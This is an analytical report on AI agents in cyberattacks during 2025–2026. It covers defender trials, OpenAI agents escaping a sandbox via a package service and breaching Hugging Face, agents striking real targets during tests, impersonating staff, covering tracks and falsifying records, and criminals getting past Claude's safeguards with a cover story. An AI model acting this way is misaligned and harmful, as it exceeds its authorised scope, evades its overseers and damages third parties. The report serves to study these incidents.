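The alias2-mini defender detected the attacker on that network after about 20 minutes, while Opus took about two hours. But alias2-mini changed none of the important passwords, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own computer. The attacker did as well as it had without a defender.

On the military network, the Opus defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The table overstates the defender's effect, because the unopposed attacker took 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended run lasted less than seven hours. A closer comparison is the first unopposed session, in which the attacker took three machines in just over four hours. The defender probably did reduce the number of machines taken, but by closer to three than 16.

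The attacker again took nothing when alias2-mini was defending, but the researchers attribute this mainly to strong passwords and limits on repeated logins that were already in place. Alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine, watched the wrong part of the network, and never detected the attack.

### Twenty runs on two defended networks

A follow-up study, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026), used the same company and military networks, mainly to test whether an AI attacker could imitate known state-backed hacking groups. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 five sets of instructions, each based on a different group, and ran each set against both defender models on both networks. The 20 runs lasted about six hours each, all with a 30-minute head start.

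The researchers counted all ten runs on the company network as wins for the attacker, which took between 2 and 12 machines in each. They counted all ten on the military network as successful defences or stalemates. However, one company run counted as a win even though only two machines were lost, which falls short of the study's own threshold for a compromise. One military run also ended with two machines lost, after the defender's session had finished, but counted as a defence.

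Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network determined who won. The parts of the military network were separated, and the attacker could not get past the edge even after tens of thousands of password guesses. On the company network, one foothold led easily to others, and the attacker gained powerful accounts because the security tools still had default passwords. In eight of the ten company runs, it took over the defender's tool for managing machines and used it to send commands.

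The network best explains the difference, since the outcome was the same whichever model defended. The earlier study supports this, because the military network was also much harder to take over when nobody defended it. But the 20 runs covered only two networks, which differed in layout, passwords and much else, so the results can't separate the effect of segmentation from that of better passwords.

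The defender still affected how much the attacker took. On the company network, the attacker took an average of 4.6 machines from Opus and 9.8 from alias2-mini, and it took more from alias2-mini with all five sets of instructions. If the defenders were equally good, all five comparisons would still favour the same one about one time in sixteen. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to passwords that alias2-mini had failed to change before the attack.

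The two studies are not independent, because both come largely from Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops alias2-mini. Both also have co-authors from the University of Naples Federico II and from CYBER RANGES, the firm that supplied the company and military networks. The second study also has authors from Johannes Kepler University Linz and PurpleAILAB in Seoul. It declares no competing interests, although good results for alias2-mini could help Alias Robotics sell the model. The model's reported failures make the results more credible, but the optimistic remarks about small models as defenders deserve some caution.

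### Detection and response

The AI defenders detected the attacker in 13 of the 20 runs, including ten within an hour. They missed it in four runs, and the other three ended without a usable measurement. On the company network, detection never changed the overall result. The fastest detection, after eight minutes, came in the run where the attacker went on to take all 12 machines, including the defender's own.

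Detection may still have limited the damage. The attacker took over an average of about six machines in the seven company runs where the defender noticed it, and nearly ten in the three where the defender did not. But two of those three runs had the weaker defender, so the comparison is weak evidence. The defenders' preparations before the attack had a clearer effect. Changing the factory passwords on security tools closed the route that attackers used most, whether or not anyone noticed an intrusion.

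These detection rates probably overstate the defenders' ability. In the first study, the researchers told the attacker to be stealthy, but its network scans and password guessing set off thousands of alerts. The defenders also had half an hour to prepare, whereas a real security team may face an intruder who arrived weeks ago. However, the defenders were AI agents that made some basic mistakes, and neither study shows how a trained human team would have done.

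They also do not show how a stronger attacker would do. Mythos Preview and the Astra models are more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, but AISI tested them only on networks without active defenders. Irregular's evasion score for GPT-6 Astra is some evidence that these models still have difficulty staying hidden, but a direct answer would require running one of them against people trying to stop it.

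## The July 2026 break-out from OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could write exploits when some of the AI agents got out of their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a real company with a security team. It is the best-documented case of agents defeating a network restriction without being asked to. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent investigation.

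### A sandbox with one permitted link

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct connection to the internet. Because agents that write programs often have to install software, OpenAI let the sandboxes contact a package service, which fetches software packages from the internet and keeps copies. OpenAI ran this service on its own network, using JFrog's Artifactory software. OpenAI says it chose this arrangement partly to limit the agents' contact with the outside world.

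The weakness of this design was that the service could reach the internet. Suppose Pellow Tiles let its database machine fetch updates from an internal update server. The database machine would still be barred from contacting the internet, but an intruder there might be able to make the update server send requests on their behalf. OpenAI's agents found a flaw of this kind and abused a permitted service, leaving the firewall intact. On 9 July, one agent took full control of its virtual machine and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it, so it went through the package service instead.

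Two models took part. The main one was an internal research prototype, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls Internal Model 1, or IM1. It was about the same size as the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release IM1, but the public could already use a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards.

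OpenAI ran both models without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that it uses as safeguards in its products. It had also reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks.

### Warning signs from May to early July

The first known attempt to get out came on 8 May, during training. An agent had a spreadsheet task that required files on the internet, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent attacked the package service to get the files, but failed. On 26 May, other agents reached the internet through the service. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access and an agent exchanging messages with others, although the agents were supposed to work separately.

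On 26 June, agents attempting the ExploitGym benchmark gained administrator rights over the package service. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage on 4 July, and responders discovered only then that agents had taken it over.

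OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed a shared login and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely concedes this. It says that the leaders of the July response did not know how significant the messages between agents were, and that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

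Training had probably made the behaviour more likely. When agents completed tasks by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, they sometimes earned a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. In a later review, OpenAI found that such probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to IM1.

### From the package service to Hugging Face

These are the main events after the tests resumed, according to OpenAI's technical report and, for the end of the intrusion, Hugging Face's timeline as relayed by Dubach. Times are in UTC.

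| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt package service |
| 9 July | Agents take over a third party's test application, which they later use as a base |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses secret credentials to an agent |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
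| 12 July | Agents spread to other servers and copy private data |
| 13 July | Agents copy source code, and Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in public |

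In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had moved through its research network until they reached a machine with internet access. The August report instead identifies the package service itself as the main way out.

The agents entered Hugging Face by uploading datasets, a route the company could hardly close because its business is hosting files that other people upload. The exposed credentials let them upload as ordinary users. They then exploited previously unknown flaws in how Hugging Face's servers process datasets. One flaw made a server disclose secrets, and another let the agents run their own commands. No patch existed for these flaws, so installing patches promptly would not have prevented the intrusion.

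After that, the agents relied heavily on stolen credentials. Within 13 hours of running their first command, they had administrator-level access to several groups of connected servers. They found credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, messaging system and VPN. They used the VPN credential to log in past the network protections meant to keep outsiders away from the company's source code, then copied the code.

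### What the agents took

According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and took complete control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied some rows from private datasets. They also changed one private repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's code, but nobody accepted it and it never reached the live service.

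Some of the stolen data came from benchmarks. Agents copied two private files, of 16 and 731 megabytes, belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. They also read ten protected rows from a dataset used for testing models. It is less clear how much of this data was solutions to the agents' own tasks. OpenAI first said the models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, but a later correction to the public record softened the wording about answer keys, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

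OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. Agents also used accounts on four other services, but OpenAI found no sign of wider damage there. Modal, the cloud company whose customer ran the hijacked test application, says its platform was not compromised.

These assurances do not cover Hugging Face's users. The 731-megabyte file came from a user's account, and the agents had no permission to read the private rows. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research servers and read 956 stored secrets. Some of these agents ran on a separate internal model related to GPT-6 Astra.

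### Who noticed

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. It reported the attack to the police before it knew the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether OpenAI's own data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring software detected the agents' attack on OpenAI's systems. During the investigation, staff found credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled as stolen. By then, more than eleven days had passed since the agents regained internet access.

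The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face, much of it over a weekend. The company's forensic reconstruction, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions. The attack is better evidence about defended networks than the laboratory tests without defenders, but it is hard to tell how much the defenders limited the damage. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face cut off access. The outside investigators think these runs ended for some reason other than running out of budget, but they do not know what it was.

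OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often stated what they were doing in their written reasoning. But OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning how this breach happened, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

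### The METR and Redwood investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on the agents' behaviour. It reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents when the tests resumed. About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned channel, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on IM1 and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

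The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test's marking program worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags that would count as answers, but some had read the ExploitGym paper and expected its check for use of the assigned flaw to disqualify them. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were trying to steal the test answers, and much of the press repeated that explanation.

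OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check. The agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had, so the attack was useless even for cheating. OpenAI accepted in its August publications that this reasoning kept many agents going, but it also described the search for solutions online as a main cause. The two motives probably overlapped, since agents pursued different aims and some had first gone to Hugging Face to look for solutions.

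Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could have completed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. An agent with a solvable task had less reason to look for another way to pass.

The investigation was narrow in scope. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI set the period they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives this period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal period as 26 June to 13 July but say that nearly all their material dates from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore did not cover the warning signs in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also did not cover the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how training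 had produced the behaviour.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and argued for compulsory investigations after serious incidents.

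The amount of material was a bigger practical problem. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators caught several of its errors and expect they missed others. About 7% of the records also contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, although all the cases they found were small experiments.

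The agent counts are probably the most reliable findings, because the investigators could trace a sample of messages to the agents that sent them. The investigators estimate that their records cover the senders of well over 95% of the messages. The account of motive depends more on interpretation, but many quoted passages of the agents' reasoning support it.

### Failed containment or hardened targets?

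Some security practitioners, including Dan Guido, called the incident a containment failure that happened with safeguards off. OpenAI placed more emphasis on its agents' skill, writing in its technical report that they could "successfully attack hardened production environments". Both OpenAI and one of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a "warning shot".

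The first reading explains well why the agents got out. OpenAI was testing dangerous skills in sandboxes that shared a service with a route to the internet. The service had already failed in May and June, and staff had let a test continue after an alert. The missing safeguards also mattered. OpenAI later measured how often models attacked outside systems during ExploitGym and found that its products' instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

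But poor containment cannot explain how far the agents got afterwards. Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's sandbox, and OpenAI's carelessness did not make them easier to break into. Even the escape took skill, because OpenAI had blocked the flaw behind the June takeover and the agents found another way through within a few hours of renewed testing, or a day at most. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points out that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI's review with finding eight flaws. Also, a criminal with a model like IM1 would not switch the safeguards on.

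OpenAI never says what it means by "hardened". AISI listed the controls on Zero Energy, so readers could judge how difficult the network was. OpenAI gives no such list for Hugging Face, and some of what it does report suggests the systems there were not well hardened. Servers that opened files from strangers also held credentials for the production environment, and those credentials gave access to many other systems. If Hugging Face had kept fewer secrets within reach of those servers, it would probably have lost less.

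Some of its defences held. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran commands on a server but could not read the wider system's stored secrets. The agents broke into a working commercial network whose protection seems to have been real but uneven. The published evidence does not support calling it hardened. That description also suits OpenAI, because it makes the models sound more capable and the company less negligent.

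Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's July statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained instead that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Hutchins may be right about the publicity, but OpenAI is not the only source of evidence for the attack. Hugging Face had reported an intrusion by an AI agent five days before OpenAI said anything, and had recovered its own records of it.

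### How much one case can show

The case provides evidence of capability that the Zero Energy test lacked because of the router error. The agents started outside Hugging Face, found a way in, gained more access rights, moved to other machines, located private data and copied it out. No laboratory test described so far covers this whole sequence against a real company.

The success also took a lot of computing. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some agents ruined their own chances to gather information for the others. OpenAI has not published the computing budgets, so nobody outside the company can compare them with those of the runs on Zero Energy. The case therefore gives little evidence of what one agent with a small computing budget could do to a company like Hugging Face.

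The break-out is even weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, the model available to the public. IM1 agents found the flaws at Hugging Face, and a Sol agent then repeated one of the attacks. Repeating an attack is easier than discovering it. In AISI's later test, Sol never completed Zero Energy.

The evidence on propensity is more troubling. OpenAI had told the agents to attack particular programs, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized". Of the 533 agents that had been in the unsanctioned channel for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. At least one refused after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious.

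An AI agent can break into a company's servers without intending harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was trying to pass a test, but Hugging Face still lost control of its servers.

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. The setting was unusual, since the agents were in a hacking test, had very large budgets and ran mostly on a model trained for persistence. An office assistant with an ordinary task might behave differently, although the agent that attacked the package service on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet. The scale of the July attack may have been a rare accident, but for two months agents had shown that they were willing to look for a forbidden way out.

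Outsiders cannot calculate how often such break-outs happen, because OpenAI has not published how many comparable tests it ran without one. The actions of the 700 agents are closer to one event than to 700 separate decisions to break into a company, because the agents read the same messages and most ran on the same model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has argued that a full investigation should also establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. OpenAI has offered its own answers to both questions, but no outsider has checked them.

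Even a low rate of attacks may not be reassuring when a developer runs so many agents at once. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of them. A hundredfold reduction, which OpenAI reports for its product safeguards, would still leave seven attackers. This comparison is rough, because OpenAI measured the reduction in a separate experiment. But on 11 July a single agent found the first flaw at Hugging Face, and hundreds of others joined it within hours.

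## Other cases of agents reaching real systems without permission

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its own test records and found that its models had also broken into real systems. More cases emerged in the autumn. In many of these cases, the agent had no barrier to get past, so its behaviour isn't evidence that agents can defeat network restrictions. Suppose a company tests an agent on a copy of its web shop and forgets to disconnect the test machine from the internet. If the agent attacks another company's shop, it has reached a real system without permission, but it didn't have to bypass a network restriction to get there.

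### A connection left on by mistake

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had compromised three organisations during capture-the-flag tests. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model not intended for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic was running the tests with the company Irregular, and a misunderstanding between them had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic says that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, and that the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the public versions.

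Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, according to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation in six of those runs (about one in 23,500), and that four of the six affected the same organisation.

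Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how a simulation could lead to a real break-in. One scenario tested whether a model could help a disloyal employee get into a company's production database. Irregular made up a name for the company without noticing that it matched a real internet domain. The instructions gave the model this name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. In the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, usually after hundreds of turns, models attacked the real domain instead. They exploited vulnerabilities, extracted credentials and reached a production database. In one run, a model moved on to a different site with a similar name and collected publicly posted credentials.

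The victims and the data were real, but Irregular says that the site lacked several common security practices and that most frontier models could easily exploit it. Irregular has a reason to play down the attack, since its own mistake exposed the site. However, OpenAI's account of a similar case also describes simple methods. According to the software vendor Hexnode, one of OpenAI's models attacked a live site during an Irregular test, using a basic vulnerability and credentials it found. OpenAI said that the model had used no zero-day and had not escaped from a sandbox.

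These runs are also poor evidence that the models were willing to attack real organisations. A model that believed it was in a simulation had good reason to treat a site with the right name as part of the exercise. That explanation is less convincing for the run in which the model went on to a site with a different name.

Moon (2026) writes in *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* that Meta and Google also had cases in tests with Irregular, and that The Wall Street Journal reported Google's in September. But Irregular says all the later disclosures stem from the issue a customer first made public on 30 July. Adding up the companies' announcements may therefore count one faulty scenario several times. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its own in September.

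### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker could, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI found that in ten of the runs, agents had gone beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It published the results on 4 August, the same day that a second tester reported more cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

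In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. It proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project, then invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent strangers files intended to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

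None of the most serious attempts worked. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it considers several cases close calls because people's caution, rather than a technical barrier, stopped the agents.

AISI says that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox in this incident, and Scientific American reported the same. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) is therefore wrong to count it among three major incidents of agents evading their sandboxes. The agent behind the supply-chain attempt did get past some network restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, but AISI had left access to GitHub open.

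AISI's report is unusually useful because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 runs, or 3%, with an interval of almost zero to 15%. The other five models stayed in bounds in all 44 of their runs.

These intervals assume that the runs were independent, which they were not. One agent left behind messages, accounts and other materials that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without leaving the permitted scope. This probably raised the rate, though AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

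It is unclear how well the agents understood what they were doing. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, calls it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against real people". The agent covered up the earlier activity, which suggests that it expected somebody to look, but it might have done the same if it thought it was playing a realistic game.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general monitoring, and nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened.

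AISI has since measured this kind of behaviour in a full simulation, where an agent cannot reach a real person. In September, it reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, had attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. These results compare two models more fairly than the July figures do, because AISI set out to measure the behaviour. The gap may reflect skill as well as how often the models attempt such attacks, since AISI counted completed attacks and a weaker model's attempts may fail. A model that recognises a simulation might also behave differently on the real internet.

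### Agents looking for public statistics

The agents in these tests were told to hack something, so it is less surprising that they hacked the wrong target. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found evidence of similar behaviour in agents that seem to have been doing ordinary research.

In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues at Transluce (2026) examined public records of about 30,000 scans that agents may have requested from a web security service between November 2025 and September 2026. They conclude that agents used the service to get past restrictions on their internet access, and link at least some of the activity to groups of agents previously attributed to OpenAI. The clearest signs of this activity begin on 6 March 2026, two months before the earliest incident then known. On three occasions, the agents also tried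 to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website with health statistics.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two more attempts, against a US Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada. Both were rudimentary and failed. On 17 June, agents sent the Education Department's site more than 200,000 requests, including a basic attempt to make its database accept an unauthorised query, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). The agents seem to have been looking for the answer to a benchmark question about school counsellors and race-related bullying. The benchmark, Google's DeepSearchQA, tests research rather than hacking.

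Other agents probed sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and agencies in five states. They used aggressive tactics that stopped short of hacking, though some broke the sites' rules. Cable and colleagues found no case in their data of agents obtaining non-public information. Their data do not cover every incident. In a separate case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal.

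OpenAI acknowledged in September that its agents had probed US government sites. But according to Bot Mutiny, Transluce does "not confidently attribute" the two failed hacking attempts to OpenAI, and says only that the tactics are consistent with earlier activity attributed to the company. Without the developer's records, outsiders also can't tell what instructions the agents had.

### Gemini agents and Epoch AI's website

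In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would break rules when they faced an impossible task. It used Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in protections on, which in that respect makes the test closer to public use than those by AISI and Anthropic. The target was Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

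Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that Trajectory Labs asked the agents for the official answers to ten FrontierMath problems that did not exist. Trajectory Labs repeatedly told the agents never to give up, but did not tell them to break into websites or pretend to be anyone else.

On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private records of FrontierMath tests, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. (Punto Informatico reports that there were 80 agents in the test.) Epoch AI's staff noticed and set up a decoy for the agents to query and a "hotline" for writing to employees. In three hours, the agents sent the decoy 36,411 requests, more than three a second, and wrote 487 messages, some in the names of real staff. They also tried over 200 times to open the private test records.

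Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October and says that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs learned what had happened by reading the agents' transcripts and warned Epoch AI the next morning, but Epoch AI had already responded.

The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents worked out that they were on a copy and reached the real site, despite a redirect that Trajectory Labs had set up to prevent this. Trajectory Labs blocked that route, but an agent found another. A stricter control then stopped direct connections to the real site, but an agent still obtained the site's public pages.

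The agents got past several restrictions in a row, even as Trajectory Labs added new ones in response. But the website they reached was public, and they did not get past the barriers around Epoch AI's private records.

From 26 October, Epoch AI agreed to further experiments in which the agents had internet access. The agents sent the decoy another 65,000 requests and again impersonated staff. Because Epoch AI had consented, these runs are better seen as a test of its website than as another unauthorised intrusion.

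The agents succeeded against weaker targets. On a copy of the site that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, one agent shared a technique with the others, and another used it to obtain credentials and finish the task. In completely isolated environments, agents tried to turn off a mock control that appeared to block their connection, and succeeded in all three complete runs. With only three runs, the true success rate could be as low as 29%.

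Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. It has admitted failings in its procedures, including running experiments without consent. The model's name also comes from Trajectory Labs, and Epoch AI did not independently verify which models took part.

It is unclear how far the result applies to normal work. A manager at Pellow might innocently ask an agent for a supplier's price list that does not exist, but probably wouldn't order it never to stop looking. Trajectory Labs has shown that this kind of pressure can lead agents to attempt hacking even with their safeguards on. To measure the effect of the pressure, researchers would have to give similar agents the same impossible task and let them give up.

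### Which barriers failed

OpenAI reported that, on 20 September, an agent in one of its training runs got past a filter on name lookups and then contacted an outside chatbot. A name lookup is the step in which a computer finds the numerical address behind a web address.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What separated agent and target | What the agents reached | Who found out | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
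| Disclosed 30 July | Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Only the target's own security, as the test was online by mistake | Systems of three organisations | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Disclosed in August | An OpenAI model | Only the target's own security, as the test was online by mistake | A live website and its credentials | Irregular | Irregular |
| 25–28 July | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Very little, as AISI had allowed internet access | Real people and a public software project, without a successful attack | AISI | AISI |
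| From March or earlier | Unidentified agents, some linked to OpenAI | Restrictions on the agents' web access | Public data | Transluce | Cable and colleagues |
| May and June | Unidentified agents | The government sites' own security | Public data | Transluce | Cable and colleagues |
| 20 September | An OpenAI model in training | A filter on name lookups | An outside chatbot | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 20 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Only the target's own security, as internet access was on | A public website | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |
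| 23 October | Gemini 4 Argon | A redirect, then further blocks | The same public website | Trajectory Labs | TecnoAndroid |

In the table, the agents that defeated a restriction on their own access then reached only public information or a public service. The agents that got into private systems had an open connection and, at least in the case Irregular describes, a poorly protected target. Unlike the Hugging Face intrusion, none of these cases involved both defeating a restriction and getting into a private system.

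These cases still matter for anyone who relies on outbound restrictions. A filter that lets an agent fetch a public page against its operators' wishes may also let it send data out. At Pellow, a restriction like the ones that failed on 23 October might be all that keeps an agent from copying customer records to an outside service. The agents in the October test did not try this, so we can't tell from this case whether they would have succeeded.

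### Why the cases do not add up to a rate

AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12, while Anthropic found unauthorised access in one in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, although Mythos 5 was involved in both. Much of the gap arises because AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only the six runs in which a model got into an organisation's systems. By Anthropic's standard, AISI might have counted no cases, and zero in 122 runs would be compatible with a rate of one in 23,500.

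The runs differed too. AISI gave every agent internet access and a hard task. Anthropic's total covers all the runs in which Claude could have obtained access, including any in which it had no reason to look outside the test environment. Irregular reports a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 "advanced simulations", which is in line with Anthropic's but is based on Irregular's own mix of tests.

None of these results measures how often agents reach real systems without permission in ordinary use. They come from hacking exercises, mostly with safeguards off, and the October test gave agents a task they could not complete. AISI says there is "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". The agents looking for school statistics come closest to everyday work, but nobody outside the company that ran them knows how many similar agents found the statistics without attacking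 anything.

The reports also don't show how many cases escaped notice. Anthropic carried out its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. Transluce told the Education Department about the June requests 100 days after they happened, and it found them only because a public web archive had kept a record. Irregular points out that hacking tests are particularly hard to monitor because the agents are supposed to be attacking, so monitoring software flags almost everything. No company has published an estimate of the share of violations its reviewers miss.

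Companies also differ in what they disclose. In May and June, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages and imitated one of its administrators. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. Anthropic published how many incidents it had and how many runs it had searched. A company that searches thoroughly and reports everything can easily appear to have a worse record than one that does neither.

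Outside investigators could make the companies' accounts easier to compare. Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine its three July incidents for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. Those terms are much broader than OpenAI's for the Hugging Face investigation. AISI also intends to commission a review from METR. If METR applies the same definitions to both sets of transcripts, it could establish whether Mythos 5 behaved differently in the two settings or whether AISI and Anthropic were mainly counting different things.

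## Intrusions by people directing AI agents, 2025 to early 2026

By the summer of 2025, some criminals and spies were giving AI agents much of the work of attacking real organisations. These attacks were deliberate, unlike any by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI's own agents. At least two groups used the public version of Claude and got past its safeguards by posing as security testers.

These cases had real victims, so they are evidence about outcomes, and they give some idea of uplift. But no one who reported on them saw a whole attack. A model's developer can read what an attacker asked the model to do, but sees the victim's network mainly through the model's output. An investigator who finds the attacker's files may not know which model helped write them.

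### Data theft and extortion in the summer of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic says the campaign "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, so the 17 are not all confirmed breaches.

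The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions with their preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN login points for weaknesses. During live intrusions, it collected credentials and helped the criminal gain more access rights and move between machines. It also extracted and sorted Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and restricted defence documents.

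This criminal only threatened to publish victims' files, whereas ransomware gangs usually lock them. Claude Code analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, then wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic also mentions some above $500,000. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

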